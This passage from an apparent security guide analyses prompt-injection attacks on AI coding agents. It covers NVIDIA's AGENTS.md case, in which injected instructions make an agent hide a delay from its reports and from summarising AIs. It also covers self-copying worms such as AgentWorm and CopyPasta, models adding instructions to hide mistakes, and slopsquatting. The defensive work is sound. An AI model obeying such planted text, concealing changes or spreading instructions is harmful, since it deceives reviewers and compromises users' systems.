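Phrasing mattered less. Very short, indirect requests lowered the attack's success rate from 25.8% to 20.5%, probably because the agent did less work and stopped before it reached the payload. In Zhu and colleagues' case study, it made 37 tool calls after the short request and 52 after the normal one. Zhu and colleagues suggest elsewhere that the agent explored the projects more thoroughly after short requests and found the poisoned files, but warnings did not increase and the agent completed fewer tasks. The statistical evidence is thin (*p* = 0.036, with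 three phrasings compared against the normal one), so terse requests are not a reliable defence.

Adding security rules to the agent's instructions raised the warning rate from 10.1% to 14.8%. The attack success rate was 22.3% with the rules and 22.6% with no supporting instructions. Zhu and colleagues attribute the similar success rates partly to warnings that came after the payload had run. A tester should therefore record when the agent warned the user as well as whether it did. In an automated job, even an early warning helps only if something stops the job in response.

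### Why results differ between agents

In TrojanBench, the success rate depended more on the model than on the harness. Changing the model with the same harness moved the rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, while changing the harness with the same model moved it by at most 9.1. Claude Opus 4.8's rate stayed between 27.6% and 29.4% in every harness, and GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed between 57.1% and 64.7%. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should choose a model for its safety before they choose an agent for its tools.

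Zhu and colleagues' figures make that conclusion less certain. GPT-5.4 let 22.6% of attacks through in Codex but only 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source harness. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Yang and colleagues gave all four harnesses the same tool protocol, which may have removed some differences that matter in normal use. Another possible reason is that the agent completed fewer tasks in OpenCode (20.6%, against 36.8% in Codex), and an agent that stops early may never reach the payload.

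The task scores are doubtful. For the same Codex runs, Zhu and colleagues give a completion rate of 36.8% in their inventory of runs and 64.3% in their main results. The inventory also lists no completed tasks in 610 runs of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent with the lowest attack rate (6.6%). Either the scoring failed or the agent rarely finished its work, so the low attack rate is weak evidence that the agent resisted the attacks.

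A newer or larger model is not always safer. GLM-5.3 let through about half as many attacks as GLM-5.2 (28.4% against 55.7%), but DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the smaller V4-Flash (61.4% against 53.6%). TrojanBench did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so these rates may not apply to them.

The form of the payload matters at least as much. GPT-5.6 Terra carried out none of the 43 written instructions in the GitHub replay, yet 64.3% of the TrojanBench attacks succeeded against it in Codex. The replay tested whether the model would obey a stranger's text, while TrojanBench mostly tested whether it would notice dangerous code before running it. A company that tested only for obedience would miss an agent's failure to notice dangerous code. Researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA found a similar gap in Cursor, which blocked a command they had injected through a GitHub issue but installed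 a malicious package from a pull request.

Attacks also carry over unevenly from one agent to another. Theft attacks that TrojanForge developed against Claude Code succeeded in 78.6% of replays on the other three harnesses, each running its usual model, while attacks developed on those harnesses succeeded in 32.3% of replays on Claude Code. A disguise that gets past a more careful agent tends to work on less careful ones, so a fixed set of attacks developed against a less careful agent is a poor test of a more careful one.

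### Teams of agents

The example company may hope that agent B's review will catch what agent A misses. *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development* (Bowers, Khapre and Kalita, 2025) tested several such teams of agents on 164 short Python problems. After the coding agent wrote its answer, a simulated attacker inserted a function meant to send a password file to an outside address. The attack succeeded if the function was still in the team's final code.

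The results for GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest of the three models, were as follows when the attacker could alter every new version of the code.

| Team | Attack succeeded | Model calls for all 164 problems, without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Coder | 100% | 164 |
| Coder and tester | 100% | 347 |
| Coder, reviewer and tester | 6.7% | 529 |
| Coder, tester and security agent | 0% | About 511 |

The tester did not help because it checked only whether the code gave the right answers, and the extra function did not change them. The reviewer rejected most of the altered code even though its instructions were to judge correctness, not security. But each rejection sent the code back to the coder, and under continued attack the number of calls rose to 1,153.

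The team with a security agent did best. That agent's only job was security, and it checked the final code, so the other agents could not add anything afterwards. Bowers and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not either. In a real pipeline, this advantage would disappear if someone could change the code between approval and release.

The result also depended on the attacker not trying to influence the security agent's judgement. The attack succeeded in 15.9% of cases when a comment beside the function falsely claimed that the code would never run, and in 72.0% when the comment contained nine examples of security verdicts, seven of them wrong. The attacker could influence the agent through the code because the agent had to read the code to judge it. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* warns more generally that agents used to find flaws can give attackers a way into the host machine.

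With two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Code Llama 7B, the team with a reviewer let through about 95% of continued attacks, so a reviewer helps only if its model can recognise the problem. In the coder-and-tester team, an attack made only once succeeded about a quarter of the time with these models, against 92.5% with GPT-4.1-mini. The lower rate is misleading. The smaller models were worse at programming, and the attack probably failed more often because their code usually failed its tests and the coder's next attempt no longer contained the inserted function.

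The experiment is a limited guide to current teams because the models are old, each result is an average of only three trials, and every problem fits in one function. A reviewer would have a harder job in a project with thousands of lines. Still, the poisoned examples show why the company should test agent B with text aimed at it as well as with malicious code.

### NVIDIA's AGENTS.md case

NVIDIA's April 2026 article *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an attack that passed through a package, a coding agent and a summary. NVIDIA demonstrated the attack on a small program that its own security testers had written, and there is no sign that anyone used it against a real project.

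The program printed a greeting and depended on a package that the testers had made malicious. They asked Codex to change the greeting. When Codex built the program, the package's code checked for a setting found in Codex's environment, so it would stay inactive on an ordinary developer's computer. After finding the setting, the code wrote a new AGENTS.md, the project's instruction file.

The file told the agent to ignore the user's request, add a five-minute delay to the start of the program and leave the delay out of its reports. It also told the agent to write a code comment asking any AI system that summarised the change not to mention the delay. Codex did this, and the summary of the resulting pull request omitted the delay. In the modified program that NVIDIA published, the greeting is unchanged. Someone who relied on the summary would have approved a change nobody had requested.

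NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI in July 2025. In August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond what a compromised dependency already poses, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, because the attacker must already be able to run code in the build. A malicious package could steal any secrets available there, or put the same delay in its own code without involving an agent. Anyone who read the changed lines would see the delay and the comment.

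But an attacker who controls a package does not necessarily control the project that uses it. In NVIDIA's test, the agent had no internet access, so code running in its container might have had no way to send out what it found. The agent's pull request did leave the container, and it carried the agent's authority as its author. Once merged, the change would become part of the project's source code and remain there after the company removed the malicious package. The agent therefore adds to what an attacker can do against a team that keeps its builds isolated and reads summaries more carefully than code. OpenAI's argument is much stronger for a team whose builds already have release credentials and open internet access.

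Later work also suggests that an attacker may not need a compromised dependency. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that researchers from the security company Novee showed in August 2026 that a writable AGENTS.md could carry an attacker's instructions from one stage of a Codex workflow to the next. Their attacks on coding agents started with only a GitHub issue. OpenAI then separated the stages in its own repository and documented the file as untrusted input. For the example company, a test of agent A should therefore include an instruction file that appears during the build, and the tester should compare the summary with the changed lines.

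## Testing whether an agent copies instructions onward

When agent A obeys an instruction in an issue, the damage is limited to what agent A can reach. The damage can spread further if the instruction also tells the agent to repeat it in whatever the agent writes. Each agent that obeys such a self-copying instruction becomes a new source of the attack, much as a computer worm uses every machine it enters to reach others.

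For the infection to continue, an agent must read the text, obey it and write it into an artefact of its own. The text must also still work after any summarising or rewording, and reach another agent that can write where others read.

In the example pipeline, a stranger could use an issue to ask agent A to add a hidden paragraph to the library's usage note. Agent C publishes the note with the library, and a customer's agent reads it while adding the library to a program. If that agent copies the paragraph into its own project's documentation, the infection has spread beyond the company. Agent B might follow such instructions just as readily, but it can't pass them on if no other agent reads its review comments.

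This kind of spread needs no software flaw. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) distinguishes it from worms in which an agent itself breaks into machines and starts copies of its own program there.

### When the spread sustains itself

The expected number of new infected artefacts that each infected artefact causes is

R = n × p × c

Here *n* is the number of agents that read the artefact before someone removes it, *p* is the chance that a reading agent obeys, and *c* is the chance that an obedient agent writes a copy that still works on the next reader. If R is above 1, the expected number of infections grows with each round. If it is below 1, the infection dies out.

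GPT-5.6 Luna obeyed 19% of the attacks in the GitHub replay. If *p* is that rate and half the copies work, R is 10 × 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.95 with 10 readers and 1.14 with 12. One infected file would then lead to an expected 0.6 newly infected files in the tenth round with 10 readers, and 3.7 with 12.

An infection with R = 0.95 can still do a lot of damage, because it reaches an average of 20 files, counting the original, before it dies out. At R = 1.14, if the 12 readers act independently, an infection that starts with one file dies out by chance about three times in four. So a few test chains that die out don't show that R is below 1.

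The estimate of *p* is also too rough to show whether R exceeds 1. Eight successes in 43 attempts fit a true rate of roughly 10% to 33%, so R for 10 readers could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.6. Some newer models obey injected instructions less often. About 3.8% of "stronger" injections still succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. At that rate, with half the copies working, an infected file would need 53 readers to sustain the spread. A popular package could easily have that many, unlike a little-used internal module.

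An average value of *n* hides such differences. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) notes that the threshold for spread falls toward zero in scale-free networks, where a few members have a very large number of connections. A project template that thousands of developers copy is one such member, and it could keep an infection going even if most infected files had almost no readers.

### Measuring the chance of copying

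The company can estimate *p* and *c* for its own agents by extending the obedience test. The tester plants an instruction to put the harmless marker in any documentation the agent writes, and to pass the same instruction on. The tester then gives a fresh agent a task in the repository that the first agent changed, and repeats this for several hops on an isolated network. Afterwards, the tester can easily find and delete every copy by searching for the marker.

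The test needs at least two agents in sequence, so that the first reads the tester's wording and the second reads what the first wrote. A copied instruction works if the next agent acts on it. Comparing the wording is not enough to establish this, since a loose paraphrase may still work and an exact copy may sit in a file that no agent opens. If the real pipeline summarises text between agents, the test should too.

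### Email assistants and teams of agents

This line of research began with Morris II, which Cohen, Bitton and Nassi presented in 2024. They emailed a self-copying instruction to people who used AI email assistants. The assistants used retrieval-augmented generation, meaning they added relevant stored messages to the prompt before writing. An assistant that retrieved the infected email leaked personal data and forwarded the instruction to the next assistant. In one version, according to TechRadar's *Researchers create AI "worms" able to spread between systems*, the assistant did this when the recipient went to reply, so a person still unknowingly started each step. The infection stopped once an assistant no longer retrieved the email.

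In *Prompt Infection*, also from 2024, Lee and Tiwari moved the attack inside a single team of agents, where it spread through the messages the agents sent each other. Each agent that followed the instruction also passed it to the next without human involvement, but the infection did not persist after the session. The attack needs agents that pass free text to each other, which is common. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* examined 15 academic designs for trading with language models and found that 10 do this.

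### Coding assistants

In *Prompts Gone Viral*, Yeung (2025) of the security company HiddenLayer applied the idea to code with an attack called CopyPasta. Yeung argues that Morris II fell short in practice because people usually check an email before an assistant sends it. Developers also give coding assistants more power than email assistants have, and other people are likely to run the code the assistants write.

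CopyPasta hides its instruction in an HTML comment in a README and presents it as a software licence that must appear in every file of the project. Coding assistants treat licence terms as important, so the request looks like part of the task. Yeung asked the code editor Cursor to create a project from an infected template. Cursor wrote a new README with the same hidden comment and added a line of code that contacted HiddenLayer's website. Three other assistants, Windsurf, Kiro and Aider, also copied the text into new files.

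Yeung did not measure how often this works, and the demonstration covers one generation of copying. A person had to choose the infected template and give the assistant a task. With some assistants, that person would also see the comment or have to approve the changes. Yeung acknowledges that an attack that edits many files at once is easy to notice.

Copying can also happen without an instruction. Some coding agents write tools by imitating examples from a shared library, then store the new tools there. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted malicious examples in such libraries and surrounded the harmful code with a harmless-looking banner that agents tended to reproduce. The libraries ended up with 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious tools as the researchers had planted, and the copies could keep spreading after someone removed the originals. These multiples are not values of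 R, because they add up several rounds of copying and depend on how many tasks the agents performed. When the researchers told the agents not to copy banners, the share of tasks that added a malicious tool fell to 6.7% or less.

### AgentWorm

The most detailed measurements come from *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), first released in March 2026 as *ClawWorm*. The researchers attacked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs continuously and communicates through messaging apps. OpenClaw loads its rules from files such as AGENTS.md at the start of every session. The researchers ran several OpenClaw agents on one isolated computer and connected them through a simulated chat channel.

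An infected agent tries to persuade a newcomer to save the worm's instructions in the newcomer's AGENTS.md file. If the newcomer does so, it loads the instructions at each start, carries out the payload and passes the instructions to others in its channels. Zhang and colleagues infected the first agent themselves, and no person took part after that. They counted a trial as a success only if the newcomer saved the instructions, ran the test payload after a restart and passed the worm on during an ordinary conversation.

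This happened in 63% of 2,250 trials. The rate ranged from 40% with the model Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. In separate tests, the researchers let the worm travel through up to five agents in a row. They ran 30 of these chains for each way of carrying the text.

| What the infected agent sends | Success on a single agent, five models | Success at each hop in a chain | Mean chain length, out of 5 |
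|---|---|---|---|
| A link to a web page with the instructions | 51% | 86% | 4.1 |
| A recommendation to install a malicious skill | 82% | 96% | 4.8 |
| The full instructions in a message | 55% | 74% | 3.0 |

The chains apparently ran only on MiniMax-M2.5, the study's default model and the most compliant one, which would explain why the hop rates are higher than the single-agent rates. The differences between the rows are more informative. A link or a skill leads every new victim to the attacker's original text, so none of it is lost. When agents pass on the full text, each one rewords it a little. After several hops, a "Coordinator directive" had become a "Peer suggestion". A short pointer therefore survives copying better than a long instruction, but it also gives defenders a single page or skill to take down.

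Zhang and colleagues estimate R at 5 × 0.84 = 4.20 for agents that use MiniMax-M2.5 and 2.00 for those that use Kimi-K2.5. The 5 is the number of others an agent meets in each round, which they assume rather than measure. They then model 40,000 agents whose owners occasionally clean up infections. If owners clean 5% of infected agents per round, about 95% of agents end up infected, whichever of the five models they use. If owners clean half, 37 to 58% do. But with one contact per round instead of five, cleaning half is enough to end the outbreak, so the forecast depends heavily on the assumed number of contacts.

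The study also tested OpenClaw's own controls. Blocking shell commands stopped the payload from running, but agents still saved the instructions in 75% of trials and passed them on in 70%. An agent can therefore infect others without running the payload itself. Running all tools in a sandbox that discards file changes at the end of the session stopped the worm completely, because the instructions never reached the real AGENTS.md.

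A coding pipeline can't rely on the same protection, because agent A's changed files are its output, and a pull request carries them out of the sandbox to other agents.

### Spread across platforms and a defence

Zhang and colleagues wrote their attack for one platform. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (May 2026), Zha and Wang showed a worm crossing between platforms. They used three open-source agent frameworks, which they leave unnamed while the maintainers work on fixes. A program traced how stored text travels through each framework's source code and found 31 writable places from which text enters the model's prompt.

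Task files that an agent rereads on a schedule were the most useful to an attacker. One message in a shared channel led an agent to save the attacker's text in such a file. At its next scheduled start, the agent read the file and posted the text to the channel, where another agent picked it up. Chains of three infected agents formed within each framework and across frameworks, without human action after the first message. The two models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied every time. Zha and Wang don't report how many runs they did, and both models are old.

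They also tried to reduce the loss of meaning that had shortened AgentWorm's message chains. One model wrote candidate instructions, a second summarised or reworded them as an agent might, and a third judged whether the result would still make an agent save and forward the text. Instructions refined this way kept more of their effect than ordinary ones. The study reports this only as a trend, so it gives no value for *c*, but the finding is a reason not to rely on summaries to break a chain.

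Their defence acts when stored text returns to a model. The software that runs the agent labels each file that contains outside text or that an agent wrote after reading outside text. It then blocks the model from seeing labelled files while the agent can take risky actions, such as running commands or messaging other agents. An agent may still read a new email or web page, but afterwards it loses its risky tools, or needs approval to use them, until the software clears the model's context or a check outside the model declares the text safe. The agent also can't edit its core rule files, and its long-term memory accepts only short, structured entries.

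Zha and Wang prove that under these rules no planted text can complete the cycle in which an agent saves it, rereads it and acts on it. The proof assumes that labels never get lost and that the software controls every such read and every risky action. Its main strength is that it does not assume the model can recognise an attack. In tests on one of the frameworks, the defence blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated. They say normal work continued but don't report how much the defence slowed it.

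This would probably hinder coding agents more. If agent A begins a task by reading a public issue, it would need approval before running the tests or opening a pull request. The labels would also have to stay with a file through commits, published packages and other companies' systems, and no single agent's software controls all of these.

### What the experiments leave uncertain

Researchers have measured the chance that an agent obeys an instruction more often than the other two quantities in the threshold. AgentWorm provides the best evidence on copying, although its success rates combine copying with obeying. None of these studies measured how many agents read an infected artefact. GitHub's estimate that one upload can cause thousands of automated reads doesn't supply this number, because most of the software doing the reading can't obey a written instruction.

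Several features of the experiments probably make spread look easier than it would be in a code repository. AgentWorm could converse with its target for up to eight turns and make three separate attempts, whereas a comment in a file can't respond to objections. Success on the first attempt alone ranged from 22% to 62% depending on the model, and even that attempt allowed several turns. The simulated channels also lacked the human messages that would surround a suspicious message in real use, and the people who might notice it.

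The attack's success also depended on the platform. When Zhang and colleagues moved AgentWorm to another framework, Hermes Agent, the framework's security scanner blocked the original payloads every time. Rewritten payloads got past the scanner and succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the similar attack on OpenClaw with the same model.

The permissive settings may be less of a distortion. Zhang and colleagues searched GitHub for OpenClaw configuration files and found 36 backups of configurations people had used and 14 active deployments. All 50 left the sandbox off and commands unrestricted. People who publish their configuration files may be less careful than others, but the experiment's default settings were evidently not unusual.

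Tests that use identical agents can overestimate or underestimate how far a worm would spread. In a mixed population, a worm tuned to one model would fail on some of the agents. But if most agents run the same version of the same model, they are likely to obey or refuse together. Many outbreaks would then fail immediately while a few spread very quickly, and the average rate of obedience would predict neither outcome well.

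In other ways, AgentWorm's results may understate the danger. AgentWorm used fixed wording, but an attacker can keep adjusting the text, and doing so made a large difference in the TrojanForge experiments. The instructions were also still in the infected file after five restarts in all 90 of AgentWorm's persistence trials. A paragraph in a repository can stay there for years, and *n* includes every agent that reads it during that time.

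### Evidence from outside laboratories

The demonstration closest to everyday use involves Microsoft's Copilot for Word. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) describes how Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a document as tiny white text. When someone used the document as a source for a new one, Copilot followed the instructions and copied them into the new file. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March 2026, and two attempts to fix it failed before Måløy published his findings. Each new copy requires a person to choose an infected document as a source, but office workers often reuse documents.

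CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trains to attack its other models, discovered self-copying instructions in OpenAI's own training environments in June. OpenAI disclosed them on 25 September 2026. In the simplest case, an email asked the assistant to reply in Spanish and quote the entire message so that a scheduling system could index it. The assistant did so, and its reply therefore contained the same request for the next reader. Quoting an email is normal behaviour, so a filter that looks for overtly malicious requests could miss this request. In another case, a false system warning in a dataset led the model to delete a report and copy the attack into a file. Antipov's *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду* (2026) also lists code comments among the carriers.

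The vulnerable models in these cases were GPT-5.5 and a model based on GPT-5.4-mini. OpenAI now trains its models against such attacks and says it has seen no sign of them in a real incident or anywhere outside training. This is useful evidence about OpenAI's own systems, but the company can't inspect everyone else's repositories.

Nakibly and Babo's census of GitHub is a partial independent check. Its three categories of attack did not include spreading, but it left out source code and instruction files, where an infected coding agent would be most likely to leave copies. Attackers have used conventional malware that edits agents' configuration files, but in those cases a program does the copying, without a model having to follow an instruction. No public record so far shows a self-copying instruction spreading from agent to agent outside a laboratory or a company's own tests.

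Instructions can, however, pass from one session to the next without an attacker. When a task outgrows a model's context, the model writes a summary and continues from it. An unreleased OpenAI model put unrelated instructions into 27 such summaries, including instructions to disregard its normal constraints, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model added instructions to hide mistakes from the user. OpenAI's account does not describe these instructions being copied any further, so they are only one step of the process. A test that only plants hostile text would miss them, so a company testing its agents should also search their summaries for instructions that no person gave.

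## Checking the packages that models name

An agent can pass on something harmful without being instructed to. If it invents a package name and a stranger registers that name, another agent may install the stranger's code.

### From a name to running code

When agent A adds an entry to the example company's package list, it writes only a name and usually a version number. Agent C's job then runs a package manager, such as npm for JavaScript or pip for Python, which downloads that package and every package it depends on. One new entry can therefore bring in many packages that nobody at the company chose.

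A package's install scripts start as soon as someone runs `npm install`, before any of the project's own code loads, according to TrustedSec's *Shai-Hulud Is Back, and This Time It Ate the Whole Ecosystem*, an account of malware in genuine packages. The rest of the package runs when the program or its tests load it. A related tool, npx, runs a package immediately, downloading it first if it is not already on the machine.

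The package manager identifies a package by its name alone, and whoever registers a name first gets it. Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can publish on npm or on PyPI, the main Python registry, and that neither reviews first-time uploads. Registering a name because models tend to invent it is called slopsquatting.

An unregistered package name does no harm until someone registers it. In *npx Confusion*, an article for the security company Aikido, Eriksen describes following a database tool's documentation and getting an error because the package in the instructions did not exist. If someone had registered the name, npx would have asked whether to install the package, and the question would have looked the same for malware as for a genuine tool. Eriksen admits he would have just pressed y, and an automated job has no person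 to answer the question.

An invented package name is more dangerous when one agent writes it down and another installs the package later. An agent that tries to install the package straight away gets an error and can correct the dependency list. If the installation happens months later, an attacker has had that time to register the name.

### How often models invent names

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, was the first large study of invented package names. The researchers gave 16 models questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and tasks based on descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Only about 7% of the output contained an install command, so they also asked each model which packages its code needed. They counted a name as invented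 if it was missing from lists of registered packages from January 2024.

Of the 2.23 million package names that 16 models produced, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the 13 open ones. All of these models are now out of date.

An attacker has to guess which invented name a victim's model will produce, which is easier if models repeat the same names. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had already produced an invented name and ran each of them ten more times. They found that 43% of the names came back in all ten runs and 39% never came back. Because the test used only such prompts, the 43% overstates how predictable a model's answers are in general, but an attacker can find these prompts the same way the researchers did.

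Churilov gave the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries that November. Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the names did not exist when the models produced them. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name.

These rates are close to those of the commercial models of 2024, and the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, no longer stands out. The comparison is rough, though, because Churilov took names from both install commands and import statements. Spracklen and colleagues had avoided import statements because they name modules, and a module's name can differ from its package's. Python code that imports `yaml`, for example, needs the package PyYAML. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted many correct imports as inventions, and correcting this and some smaller errors lowered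 every model's rate by about a fifth. A company that writes its own checker could easily make the same mistake.

Small models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Retrieval-augmented generation reduced this to 11.5%. Companies often use small models for routine work because the models are cheap, but they should measure this rate before letting a small model edit a package list.

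Neither of the 2026 studies shows how often a current coding agent leaves an invented name in a finished project. Churilov tested models without tools, and an agent that can search the registry may correct itself. The tests also did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* that agents also invent the names of repositories and skills.

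### Whether anyone registers the names

All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of several companies' models, although the registries' rules block some of the names. Slightly more than half of the 104 are one character away from a real package's name.

Churilov could also test whether attackers use such lists, because an earlier version of the list was accidentally public for six months from April 2026. By November, someone had registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% in both groups. Publication had no visible effect, but the groups were so small that only a large effect would have shown up.

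One of the 25 registered packages had carried malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers may have registered some of them to protect the names. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had hosted malware, so an agent may recommend a package that a registry has already removed as dangerous.

The security company Koi claims that the makers of PhantomRaven, a collection of malicious npm packages, practiced slopsquatting by deliberately choosing names that models invent, but this is disputed. One of the packages is called `eslint-comments`, after the real package `eslint-plugin-eslint-comments`. A person could easily shorten the name in the same way, so this example does not show that the attackers got it from a model.

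### An invented command in 237 repositories

The best-documented case of an invented package name spreading to other agents was an accident. For *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen searched GitHub for npx commands that named packages nobody had published. One name, `react-codeshift`, appeared in more than 200 repositories.

Eriksen traced it to a single commit of 17 October 2025, which added 47 model-written skills to a public collection with no sign of human review. At least two of the skills told agents to run `npx react-codeshift` to update old code written with React, a popular tool for building web pages. The model apparently blended the names of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. It also supplied file paths inside the package that looked like those of a real tool.

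When Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026, it appeared in 237 repositories, none of them well known. About 100 were forks (copies of a whole repository) with the file still in its original place. One user had copied the file into more than 30 repositories, and somebody had translated it into Japanese.

Eriksen published an empty package under the name and tracked its downloads. It had about 74 on the first day, which is normal because registry mirrors and security scanners fetch every new package. Downloads of an unused package then usually fall to zero, but this one kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen concludes that agents were following the skills and trying to run the command. That is a reasonable explanation, but download counts do not identify the downloader, and some downloads may have come from people who copied the command by hand. The published counts also cover only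 the first few days.

Most of the copying across the 237 repositories was ordinary forking, which, unlike the infections AgentWorm produced, did not need a model to obey anything. One model invented the package name, and others probably tried to run the package. Nobody was harmed because Eriksen registered the name first. For about three months before that, anyone could have registered it and run code on the machine of each agent that followed the skill.

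### PromptMink and documentation aimed at agents

An attacker can also publish a real package and try to make agents choose it. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026), a report by the security company ReversingLabs, describes a campaign called PromptMink that has done this since September 2025. The campaign targets developers of cryptocurrency software, and ReversingLabs counted 60 packages in more than 300 versions over seven months.

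The attackers published bait packages, such as `@solana-launchpad/sdk`, that offered useful cryptocurrency functions. The bait contained no malicious code, but it depended on payload packages that stole passwords and keys. When npm removed one payload package on 7 October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and made the bait depend on it, so the bait kept its reputation.

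On 28 February 2026, a commit to an automated trading program called openpaw-graveyard added the bait package, which brought in the payload. The commit lists Claude Opus as a co-author. In a second case, a bot wrote on Moltbook, a site where agents post about their work, that it had used the same package because the package had a function it needed. Pezo believes that the attackers wrote detailed, enthusiastic README files to attract coding agents.

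The commit and the package's dependencies are on record, so there is good evidence that the malicious package entered the project. The evidence for why it was added is weaker, because the co-author line shows that the model contributed to the commit but not whether the model or its user chose the package. Pezo has no record of the session, and presents the idea that agents were the real targets as an inference from the README files and these two cases.

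Pezo writes that the evidence "strongly" suggests that Famous Chollima, a North Korean group, is responsible. Pezo bases this on the choice of targets, the hosting service, the form of the addresses to which the malware sent data, the attackers' persistence, and overlaps with earlier campaigns that researchers had attributed to the same group. These make the attribution plausible, but another group could imitate most of them. Press coverage adds no independent support, because The Hacker News (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* both repeat ReversingLabs' conclusion. They also give different alternative names for the group. The attribution matters little for the example company, because any attacker could use the same method.

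### Six checks before installation

The company can run six checks on a package before agent C's job installs it. A script outside the agents should enforce them, since an agent may skip a check that exists only as a written instruction. Asking a model whether a package is real is not enough. Three of the four models that Spracklen and colleagues tested this way could tell real names from invented ones more than 75% of the time, but a model's training data cannot show who registered a name after the training.

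An existence check catches package names that nobody has registered, which is the most common case. The table shows how all six checks would probably perform when the package exists, assuming the age check rejects packages less than 30 days old.

| Check | Invented name that an attacker registered last week | PromptMink's bait package in February 2026 | Malicious new version of a genuine package |
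|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Age | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it, unless new versions must wait too |
| Owner | Usually stops it | Uncertain | Misses it |
| Lock file | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it until someone updates the file |
| Approved list | Stops it | Stops it, unless a reviewer approved the package | Stops it if the list also fixes versions |
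| Install scripts disabled | Stops only code that runs during installation | Misses it | Stops only code that runs during installation |

It is easy to check whether a package exists, because both registries return an error for a missing name. But an attacker can make the check pass by registering the name, so Spracklen and colleagues consider comparing names with a list of known packages ineffective against this attack. A missing name should fail the build and also be removed from every file that contains it, because someone may register it later. Of the unpublished names in Churilov's experiment that someone later registered, half were still available almost three months after the count began.

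The age check uses the date the package first appeared. A fixed minimum age, such as 30 days, is simple, but an attacker can wait until the package is old enough. PromptMink's bait was about five months old when it entered the trading program. A stricter check compares the date with the model's knowledge cutoff, which is when its training data ends. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) treats a package registered after the cutoff as invented, because the model cannot have learned about it in training. This would catch a name that an attacker registered a year after the cutoff, but it would also raise false alarms whenever an agent finds a good new package by searching the web, so a person should review these cases.

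To check the owner, a reviewer compares the publisher's account with the one named on the real project's website. The package's own README can't confirm ownership, since the publisher wrote it. This check would have exposed a stranger's `react-codeshift`, because neither of the projects behind the two real tools had published it. It works less well for a package like PromptMink's bait, which did not claim to come from a known project, so a reviewer had no project account to compare with the publisher's. It also fails when an attacker takes over a genuine project's release process, as in the August 2026 case described in SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again*.

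A lock file records the exact version of every package in the project, including indirect dependencies, usually with a fingerprint of its contents. If agent C's job installs only what the file lists, it won't install a later malicious version. This is useful against packages like PromptMink's main bait package, which did not depend on the payload until its third version. But a lock file records whatever the package manager found when someone created or updated it, so it would have preserved the malware in the February commit. It also doesn't cover a command such as `npx react-codeshift`, which downloads a package from outside the project's list.

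An approved list is the strongest of the six, because it rejects every package the company has not reviewed, however old or well documented. The company can enforce it by making its machines download only from a private registry of approved packages, which also covers npx commands. The list must include indirect dependencies, since a reviewer who looked only at PromptMink's bait would have found no malicious code. Agent A must not be able to add to the list, or it could approve a package name it had invented. The drawback is that agents will often have to wait for a person to approve a package or use one already on the list.

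Disabling install scripts stops a package from running code during installation, but it also breaks some genuine packages that need a script to finish setting up. It does not stop code that runs later. PromptMink's payload, as Pezo describes it, starts when a program loads the package. In the example pipeline, agent C's job loads every package to run the tests, minutes after installing it. This is another reason to keep the release credential out of that job, even when every package has passed every check.

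## Protecting releases from hijacked agents

Package checks mostly guard against packages from strangers. But a genuine package can also become malicious in a new version if an attacker obtains the project's release credential. An attacker can use an agent in CI to get that credential, even when the agent itself has no access to it.

### From a piece of text to a release

This kind of attack begins when an agent automatically reads text written by an outsider, such as the title of an issue. The text contains an instruction to run a command, and the agent runs it in its shell. The attacker's code is now running in the agent's job, but it still has to reach a job that publishes. It can do this with a token found on the machine or through storage that both jobs use. Once the attacker can publish, users' machines install the altered version as an ordinary update.

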